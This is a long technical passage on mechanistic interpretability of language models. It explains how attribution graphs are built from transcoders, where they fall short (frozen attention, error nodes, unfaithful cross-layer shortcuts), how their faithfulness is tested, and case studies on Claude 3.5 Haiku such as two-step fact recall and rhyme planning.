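| "say D_" | 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.70 |
| "say DAG" | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| "in an acronym" | 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Error node | 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.14 |

"Digital" has the greatest influence, although it has no direct edge to the output and direct attribution would therefore assign it none. The acronym feature and the error node have equal influence, although one raised the "say D_" feature's input and the other lowered it. Influence measures how much a node was involved but not the direction of its effect, which has to be read from the edges.

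The program ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. It then does the same for the edges between them, with a threshold of 98%. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. Pruning typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges, and by the researchers' measure the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

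A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Its size depends heavily on the limit. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", the graph had 236 nodes at a limit of 95%, 137 at 90%, 55 at 80% and 27 at 70%.

### The acronym "DAG"

The researchers' main worked example uses the 18-layer model and a made-up organisation. The model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". These three letters are a single token, so the model has to choose them all in one step.

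The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Attention heads carry the signal from features active on each word to the last position, where it activates features that promote the word's first letter in the right place, such as "say D_" and "say _A". Later features for "say DA_" depend on both "Digital" and "Analytics", and the "say DAG" features that follow raise the logit of the answer.

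Two other groups of features raise that logit. One is active inside acronyms, and the other is active on an N that begins an acronym, which fits the prompt because it already supplies the first letter. Each word also has a direct edge to the answer through attention heads alone.

"National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph doesn't cover. If they are right, a word can be important to the answer and still be nearly absent from the graph.

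### Grouping features by judgement

The published diagram of this example has far fewer boxes than the graph has nodes, because each box is a supernode, a group of features that the researchers chose to treat as one. For instance, three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merged them.

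The researchers had no fixed rule for grouping features. Depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate, they grouped features that were active in similar contexts, promoted similar tokens, or had similar edges. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that is more strongly active on the word "synergy". The researchers kept it because its link with Jordan was the relevant one on that prompt.

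How the features are grouped also affects the experiments. To test the acronym graph, the researchers reversed the sign of every activation in a group and ran the model. As expected from the graph, suppressing a word's group weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Suppressing "say _A" barely changed the answer until they made the intervention five times as strong. They attribute this partly to the group having only one feature, while "say D_" has six. So a group can look unimportant because the researchers found few features to put in it.

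Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is nearly automatic. When the attention patterns stay frozen, changing a feature will almost always change its immediate neighbours as the edges predict, because the edges and the changes follow from the same weights. Experiments are more informative when they measure effects two or more steps away, such as the effect of "Digital" on the final answer.

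The diagrams also leave out features that the researchers consider necessary but boring, such as those that indicate that a prompt is a maths problem. The researchers chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain. Each diagram is therefore a human-made summary of a pruned graph, which describes the rebuilt model.

### What the graph leaves out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what a head carried from one word to another but not why it attended there. For example, given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show the copying mechanism described earlier with "Mrs Dursley", in which the heads attend to "Sally" because it came after an earlier "Aunt".

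The gap is worse in a multiple-choice question. Asked when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answers B. The graph traces this answer to features on the letter B and the tokens after it, but leaves out the important step of how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts like this, and call their graphs "essentially useless" for them.

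Error nodes are a second gap. They feed into features but have no inputs, because the researchers calculate them by subtraction and don't know what produced them. A path stops when it reaches one. In one test, Claude refused a garbled, oddly capitalised request for password-stealing code. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features behind the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably included little text like this, so attribution graphs may be least complete on the unusual inputs that safety researchers care about.

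The graph also contains only active features, so it omits features that matter because something switched them off. In Claude, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because those "can't answer" features are inactive. Similarly, unit D in the toy network was zero, yet it explained why removing B had so little effect.

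Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph by hand, but they first have to find it among tens of millions. To do this, Ameisen and colleagues paired prompts about known names, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about unknown ones, such as "Michael Batkin", and focused on features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This method works when researchers already have an idea of what to compare. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest removing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active.

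### Tracing attention

In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain where heads attend. A head's score for a position, before the model turns scores into weights, comes from matching a query with a key. If the vectors at both positions are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ*m*ᵢⱼ

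Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of a feature at the position the head reads into, *a*ⱼ is the activation of a feature at the position the head reads from, and *m*ᵢⱼ is how well the head matches the two. Constants and errors add a few more terms. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention. For each edge, the method also records how much each head contributed.

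The number of possible routes through successive attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. This method therefore uses a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The drawback is that, without transcoders in place of the MLPs, the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the attributions may hold only very close to the prompt being studied.

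On the Aunt Sally prompt, the researchers found that the heads responded to "Sally" being both a name and the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads supplied the second property by linking first names with the titles before them. When the researchers weakened the aunt-or-uncle feature where the relevant heads read it, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. They had to do this in 3 to 10% of heads, probably because others took over when they changed only a few.

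On the multiple-choice question, certain attention heads tended to attend to options with active "correct answer" features. Adding those features to a wrong option and suppressing them on the right one changed the model's choice. The researchers could not fully trace how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, because error nodes blocked the path.

Another example shows how much the choice of head can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features behind the answer receive strong input from "banana", and the features at that word don't clearly explain why the answers differ. But one set of heads attends to "banana" and carries the signal when the colour fits, and a different set does so when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' input was enough to change the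 answer from yes to no.

The method explains a head's score for one position at a time. How much the head attends to that position also depends on the scores of the other positions, so a full explanation would also cover why those were lower. For now, researchers have to look for those reasons by hand.

### Tools for other researchers

At first only Anthropic could draw these graphs for its own models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for models with public weights and a website, run by Neuronpedia, where anyone can enter a prompt and explore its graph. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library and reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with a maximum of 2 billion in earlier open-source work. The library makes the method easier to use and check, but the paper lists frozen attention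 and error nodes among the limitations that remain.

The library also needs a transcoder that someone has already trained. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software for training cross-layer transcoders. They trained one for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Their graphs freeze attention too.

### Graphs without a transcoder

The error nodes disappear if the graph uses the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B in their study of neuron circuits. They froze the attention patterns and the normalisation, as Anthropic does, and also froze each neuron's gate. Where a neuron multiplies two sums, they gave each sum half of the credit, so the total credit stays the same from layer to layer. The method takes no extra training, and every node is part of the original model.

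Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic found neurons much worse than transcoder features for this purpose. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison was incomplete, because it tested neurons only after setting all but the strongest activations to zero. They argue that new kinds of features should have to outperform neurons traced in the same way.

Neuron graphs are still hard to read. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the program selected 257 neurons, and the researchers then picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups by hand. Like Anthropic's graphs, neuron graphs need human judgement at this step, and they don't explain attention either.

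### Automatic grouping

Two projects in 2026 tried to automate the grouping. One of them, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), grouped neurons by what they did on a set of prompts. For each neuron, the program calculates how much of its activation came from each word of the prompt and how much the neuron added to each possible answer. It groups neurons with similar results, and language models then describe each group. This makes the criterion explicit, although the researchers still choose the number of groups.

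Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler approach. They gave the language model GPT-5 mini written descriptions of the features and asked it to sort them into groups. Grouping a full graph by hand takes one to two hours. Using GPT-5 mini costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. For 97 of 100 questions that required an intermediate fact, such as the state a city is in, it found a group for that fact.

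Because the sorting takes little effort, the researchers could also use it to search for interesting graphs. They grouped 1,000 graphs made from Wikipedia sentences, had another model pick out ten, and judged two of these worth reporting. In one, the model continued the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Many features for rivers were active, although the text didn't mention water, and when allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

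Because the method ignores the edges and each feature's layer and position, it groups features by what their descriptions have in common. On arithmetic prompts, the groups were too coarse to show the known steps. Patel and colleagues treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses that researchers then have to test.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activity

A transcoder learns its own way of producing an MLP's output, which may differ from the model's. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead divides up the model's own weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A remainder term covers whatever the pieces miss, so the pieces and the remainder always add up to the original weights.

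Training adjusts the pieces so that only a few are needed on any one input and the others can be removed, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the model's output. Checking every combination would be impossible, so training searches for the removals that change the output most and adjusts the pieces until those removals no longer change it. This is a stricter test than removing all the unneeded pieces at once, because it rules out pieces that only seem unnecessary when their effects cancel.

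The same procedure also works on attention layers, which transcoders don't cover. Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces with recognisable functions spread over several heads, including some that attend to the previous token. They also report less splitting of one concept into many narrow units than with transcoders, a problem that Anthropic's supernodes are partly meant to address. They then drew attribution graphs whose nodes are pieces of the weights, and used them to study how the model closes brackets and chooses between "his" and "her". So far they have applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, less than a twentieth of the size of GPT-2 XL.

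## How well a traced pathway matches the model

An attribution graph describes a rebuilt model in which a transcoder replaces the MLP layers, and the rebuilt model may work differently from the original. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Matching outputs is the weaker standard, since two sorting programs can put a list in the same order by different methods.

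### Matching the next token

In the next-token test described earlier, the rebuilt 18-layer model matched the original 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, because easy tokens would have inflated the score. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small reached 59%.

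*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model matched the original 0.6-billion-parameter model on 98.7% of tokens. The study used its own prompts, so this figure can't be compared with the 50%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still gives about 50% for cross-layer transcoders.

The 50% figure is also for the small research model. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 11.5% for that model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so graphs of Claude are based on a less accurate approximation.

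### How much of a graph is error

Researchers add the transcoder's errors back when they draw a graph, so the outputs match exactly and the next-token test no longer applies. Ameisen and colleagues instead measured how much of each graph runs through error nodes, using two scores:

- Completeness looks at one step at a time. For each node, it takes the share of the input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.
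- Replacement looks at whole paths. It is the share of the influence on the output that can be followed back to the words of the prompt without reaching an error node.

Suppose every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80 however long the chain is. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for a path of two steps and 0.41 for a path of four, because each step loses a fifth of what remains.

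The last column treats the pathway as a simple chain and raises completeness to the power of the average path length. The results are close to the reported scores for transcoders with 10 million features.

| Type of transcoder | Average path length | Completeness | Replacement | Replacement predicted by the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 2.3 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| One per layer | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

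The two types explain almost the same share of each step. The cross-layer transcoder has a much better replacement score mainly because its paths are shorter, which is an advantage only if the model's own paths are that short.

These scores are for whole graphs. Pruning a graph lowers its scores because the researchers count the removed nodes as errors. For the prompt about the International Advanced Security Group, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55 and 0.58 with 27.

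Neither score involves changing the original model. A graph could have no error nodes and still describe steps the model doesn't take.

### Activation size as a predictor

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether their graphs predict the results of interventions. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. They then compared this effect with three numbers that they already had for each feature:

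- its activation;
- the weight of its direct edge to the output;
- its influence on the output along all paths through the graph.

They took logarithms of these numbers and of the effects, calculated the correlations and averaged them. Influence predicted the effect of ablation best, direct edges came second, and activation size did worst.

This order fits the earlier reasons for distrusting raw activations and for counting effects that pass through other features. Based on the researchers' data, a display would probably be a better guide to which features matter if it ranked them by influence rather than brightness.

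Ablating a cross-layer feature is complicated because the feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 3's output depends partly on layer 2's. Subtracting the feature's vectors at both layers removes part of its effect twice, once directly and once through the change in layer 2's output. To avoid this, the researchers calculated the altered MLP outputs in advance for a range of layers, fixed those layers at the calculated values, and let the later layers respond. The measured effect depends on where the range ends, so they tried several ranges.

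Twenty prompts is a small sample, though each has many features. The researchers also keep attention frozen in their perturbation experiments, as it is in the graphs, which is an easier test than perturbing the freely running model.

In a second test, on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated each feature and measured the change in every later feature as a fraction of its original activation. The rank correlation between this change and the ablated feature's influence on the later feature in the graph was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no effect under ablation, or the reverse.

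A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs contain real information about the model. But the test compared only the sizes of effects, because influence has no sign, so it doesn't show how often the graphs are right about whether one feature excites or suppresses another.

### Where the agreement weakens

When attention is frozen, a feature's immediate neighbours almost automatically respond as the graph predicts. Only the effects further along the pathway really test the graph, and the correlation of 0.72 combines them with the easier effects on immediate neighbours.

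The local replacement model is also least accurate at reproducing the knock-on effects of a change. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in this model and the original, then compared the effects at each later layer. One layer on, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The squared error was about 0.4 times the squared size of the effect in the original model. At a similarity of 0.8, even an effect of the ideal size would have an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error at this layer comes from the difference in direction.

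The errors compound over further layers, so the direction gets gradually worse and the size can become wildly wrong. The researchers suspect this happens because the rebuilt model lacks the normalisation that regulates the original's residual stream. Larger dictionaries, which give more complete graphs, did slightly worse on direction and worse on size. A graph can therefore account for more of the activity on a prompt while predicting the effects of changes less accurately.

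Despite this, most of the interventions in the researchers' case studies worked as expected, though these were coarser tests. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features, checked only whether others went up or down, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. In principle, a graph predicts the effect of any one feature on any other at any layer, but most of these predictions remain untested.

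To change an answer, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values. When they added a feature that was absent, they often used activations well above its normal range. They suspect this was necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism. Suppose a mechanism adds 6 to a logit, but the features found for it contribute only 2 of that. Setting those features to zero lowers the logit by 2. Setting them to −2 times their original values changes their contribution from 2 to −4, which lowers the logit by the full 6.

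This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because a large enough push in the right direction could change the answer whether or not the missing 4 came from the same mechanism. A result at zero is more informative about what the features did in the normal run.

### Right outputs by different steps

A transcoder can also match a layer's output closely while computing it differently from the layer. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) used a small network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. The network uses two neurons per number, since |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these two units for each number.

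Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder memorised it, developing a feature that produced all three 1s at once, even though the network handled that list no differently from any other. Training rewards this because reproducing the list then takes one active feature instead of three.

If the second number falls slightly below 1, only the network's second output falls, whereas the memorising feature lowers all three outputs. An attribution graph for this list would therefore show connections between numbers that the network treats separately.

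Olah proposed training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, the table of slopes showing how much each output responds to each input. In the toy example, this removed the memorising feature but left some of the other features slightly inaccurate. Olah calls the note very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs the slopes.

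*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how closely the slopes of six transcoders match those of Google's Gemma 3 models. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower on cosine similarity than the models' own neurons. Almost all the match came from transcoder features that closely resemble single neurons, while the other features reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. This supports the researchers who prefer to draw graphs from neurons.

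*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on a model whose true units are known. The transcoder reproduced the MLP's output with an error of only 1%, but the vectors it learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees. Its low output error therefore made its recovery of the units look much better than it was. The sparse autoencoder did worse, with an average similarity of 0.465.

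Errors in different layers can also offset one another and so go unnoticed. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) checked for this by replacing only some of a model's layers with imitations. If late imitation layers were correcting the mistakes of early ones, a mixture of imitation and original layers could do worse than a full set of imitations. The mixtures always did better. But when the researchers left out one term from the training objective, partial replacement became much worse, even though the error in the model's internal states stayed low.

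### Skipped steps

Cross-layer transcoders have a specific problem because a feature in an early layer can write the output of a much later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a hand-built two-layer network. The network has four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each either 1 or −1, and outputs yes if *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences, and one neuron in the second layer combines their results.

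A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each responded to one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph would show one step from input to answer, but the real network needs two and fails if the second-layer neuron is removed. Separate transcoders for each layer learned the correct two steps.

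The penalty on active features encourages this shortcut. It increases with the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2. If four separate features each write a vector of length 1 to one layer, their lengths add up to 4. One early feature that does everything therefore receives a smaller penalty than a series of features that follow the model's steps.

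The same pattern appeared in real models. A cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs made with a cross-layer transcoder for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, features in the first two layers made nearly all the contribution to the top logit, while with separate transcoders the contribution was spread evenly over the layers.

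The two kinds of graph can also lead to different conclusions about the same answer. The Gemma model completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The graph from separate transcoders contains general features for lists of present-tense verbs and features that promote forms of "sell", which suggests that the model mostly uses general language patterns and adds a small correction from memory. In the cross-layer graph, the features that promote "sell" connect mostly to features in the first two layers, which suggests that the model has simply memorised the text.

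The verb-list features seem to be general. They were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists, and in none of 20 prompts without them. The researchers found no counterpart to them in the cross-layer graph. They acknowledge that they don't know the true mechanism, and that the cross-layer graph could be right about this phrase. The toy network is also tiny, and a lookup table that works for 16 inputs may be impossible for ordinary language.

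One suggestion is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to. A reader who had tried something similar on a Qwen model reported little change in how the active features were spread over the layers.

### A test on a known mechanism

Researchers rarely know the mechanism behind a real model's behaviour in advance, but earlier researchers had worked out a few of GPT-2 small's behaviours by other means. For example, given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model gives higher probability to two-digit endings above 11. In 2023 Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this to MLP neurons that lower the scores of earlier years and raise those of later ones.

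Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the model and drew a graph for this prompt. Many of the most influential features were related to larger numbers, and Goodfire found them without the laborious interventions used in the original study.

The details matched less well. One of the most influential features mainly promoted endings above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another affected the scores only when the starting year ended in 11. A third, ranked 14th of 137, promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. A fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones and was active in phrases such as "pros and cons".

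Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, which may have let in some irrelevant ones, whereas the earlier study combined many prompts. Goodfire also measured each feature's effect by direct attribution, which ignores how features work together. So the graph might be untidy because of the transcoder or because of Goodfire's analysis. Either way, someone who had only this graph would have found the right general idea along with several features that don't fit it.

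### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit's faithfulness score can depend on how the test is run. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined circuits from earlier work, including GPT-2's name-choosing circuit, and changed seemingly minor details of the test. Replacing the signals outside the circuit with values from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Averages over more prompts gave higher scores.

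The score also depended on whether the researchers ablated parts or connections. Ablating every part outside a circuit leaves all the connections between the circuit's own parts intact, including some that aren't in its diagram, while ablating connections removes those as well. A score such as the 87% reported for the name-choosing circuit therefore reflects both the circuit and the test, and a different test might have led the researchers to a different circuit.

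Even with a fixed test, more than one explanation may pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. When they started from possible algorithms instead, more than one passed the causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

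A circuit can reproduce a model's output and still be incomplete, in some cases because the model has backup parts. Suppose a network's output is the larger of two units, A and B, and both equal 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output, and so does a circuit with only B. Both pass a test of whether the circuit is sufficient, but each leaves out the other unit. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues note that the measured effect of a part is still well defined in such cases. The data can't settle whether the mechanism is located in that part.

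Large models have more redundancy than these tiny networks, but researchers have more evidence about them than whether a circuit gives the right answer. Testing additional interventions can rule out some candidate circuits. In the example, removing A and B together would show that both circuits were incomplete.

### Features in untrained networks

A convincing feature might also come from the method or the text rather than from anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters, which could not predict text.

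For each autoencoder, another language model generated descriptions of 100 features. The researchers then tested how well it could identify whether the marked words in a passage matched a given description. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance.

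Random layers scramble a word's vector in the same way each time, so information about which word it was can survive. An autoencoder can then recover a feature for "bridge", and the description "active on the word bridge" will be correct. The features of random models were simpler than those of trained models and tended to be active on one or a few words. In trained models, features became less tied to single words in later layers.

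Heap and colleagues found that a high average score for descriptions isn't enough to show that the features took part in a learned computation. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Trained and random models differed more when the models were smaller, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found a clear difference between trained and random ones.

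The dead salmon experiment described earlier was the same kind of warning for brain research, and Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result in BERT. They gave it random parameters, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activity for each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5% significance level. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activity, also predicted this better than chance. The network had learned nothing about films or opinions, but its activity probably still reflected which words were in the review, and words such as "awful" help predict whether a review is positive.

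### Comparing with random networks

The obvious remedy is to run the same analysis on random networks and see whether the trained one does better. Méloux and colleagues turn this into a statistical test:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048. The trained network therefore has to beat all 20 to pass at the 5% level.

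Comparing probes on a trained model with probes on random networks rules out many findings, but not all. In trained BERT, probes for whether a review was positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers differed significantly. A third test was whether a small Pythia model's activity reveals where places are on a map. The random versions in this test kept the trained word vectors, but the trained model's final layers still did clearly better.

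The same test could be used for circuits, with the circuit's accuracy in place of the probe's, but it wouldn't establish whether an explanation is faithful. A graph could correctly describe the calculation that a random network performs. Beating random networks shows that a method has found something that came from training, but not that the graph has the steps right. Méloux and colleagues themselves call the test a very low bar.

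### Predictions, uncertainty and purpose

A proposed stricter test treats an explanation as a simpler model that researchers use to answer questions about the original. They first state which questions they want answered, such as what happens to the output when they ablate each of a set of features. They also state what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. The explanation's score is its average error over those questions, including any they didn't use to build it.

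For the acronym graph, this would mean predicting how much each of many ablations should lower the logit of "DAG" before running any of them. Researchers could not choose the range of layers with the largest effect after seeing the results. A graph that passed would deserve more trust than one tested on a few main arrows.

Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to report uncertainty, as in medical trials. If ten circuits fit the data about equally well, researchers should say so instead of printing one diagram. More interventions would then narrow the list, or show that it can't be narrowed with the questions asked.

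*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability claims and methods using the causal ladder, an idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers what occurs together, the second what happens when someone intervenes, and the third what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The paper also includes a pilot study of whether the wording of claims fits the strength of the evidence.

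A list of active features belongs on the lowest rung, and the ablation tests by Ameisen and colleagues belong on the second. On the third rung, researchers can easily find out what a language model would have done without a particular feature by rerunning the same prompt with that feature switched off. To say what the model would have done without the information that "Digital" begins with D, they would also need to know that their features carry all of that information, and the need for negative multiples suggests that the features often don't.

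Researchers disagree about what a perfect explanation would be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a trained network's internal steps explain its behaviour, and that the task is to extract this explanation. Méloux and colleagues take the pragmatic view that no single explanation is correct for every purpose, and that a good one lets people predict and control the system. They still think that which explanation is best for a given purpose is an objective matter.

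The licence example shows how much the assessment of a graph depends on the questions asked. Both graphs predict "sell", so they can't be separated by testing the output alone, but they can be separated by testing the verb-list features, which only one graph contains. When the researchers set those features to −0.7 times their normal values, the model wrote "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention changed the form of the verbs the model predicted in a licence the researchers had made up. The cross-layer graph gives no reason to expect either result. These results are evidence that the model has a general mechanism for the form of the verb, although they don't show how much the model relied on memory for the word "sell" itself.

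## Four answers explained by their pathways

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to explain individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They tested each graph by changing features in the original model. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, and gave most weight to changes in the model's output. Four of their cases show how far such tests can support the claim that a feature was a step in the model's reasoning.

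### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. Both routes lead to "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also has a direct positive connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", alongside the two-step route through "Texas".

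The researchers first suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital.

To swap Texas for California, they first ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the model's California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps needed stronger activations, mainly when the replacement wasn't a US state, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

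Damaging a model can easily make it answer incorrectly, but is very unlikely to make it name the capital of the state whose features the researchers inserted. The swap therefore supports the claim that, on this prompt, later parts of the model can take the state from these features and use it to choose a capital.

A successful swap at high strength doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas. Suppose the two-step route adds 5 to the logit for "Austin" and the shortcut adds 2. Swapping in California at the same strength gives "Sacramento" 5 and leaves "Austin" with 2, so the answer changes. Now suppose the two-step route adds only 2 and the shortcut adds 5. The same swap leaves "Austin" ahead by 5 to 2, but tripling the strength of the California features gives "Sacramento" 6, which changes the answer.

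Other models don't always combine two facts as well. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with written reasoning switched off. The models correctly answered only 37 to 64% of two-step questions from memory, although they had learned every fact involved, and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps.

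*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier studies that suggest one reason: a model often retrieves the middle fact, but its later layers don't use it. A "Texas" feature could therefore be active without contributing to the answer.

The steps may not happen in order either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that models recall facts probabilistically, and that recalling an earlier fact in the chain makes a later one more likely to be recalled, and vice versa. If so, "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" is a simplification even when the model uses all three.

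### A rhyme before the line

The researchers asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Those features then fed into "say rabbit" features at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end.

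The "rabbit" features also influenced the words in between. In a graph for the word "like", they promoted features for comparisons, which prepare for a phrase such as "like a starving rabbit".

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes two interventions at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a "green" feature, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" while adding "green" at each token in turn, and this affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

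They then added "rabbit" or "green" features to a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. This figure measures how often the intervention worked, not how often the model plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

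The evidence from the carrot couplet supports the claim that the model represented a possible last word before writing the line, and that this representation affected the last word and the words leading up to it.

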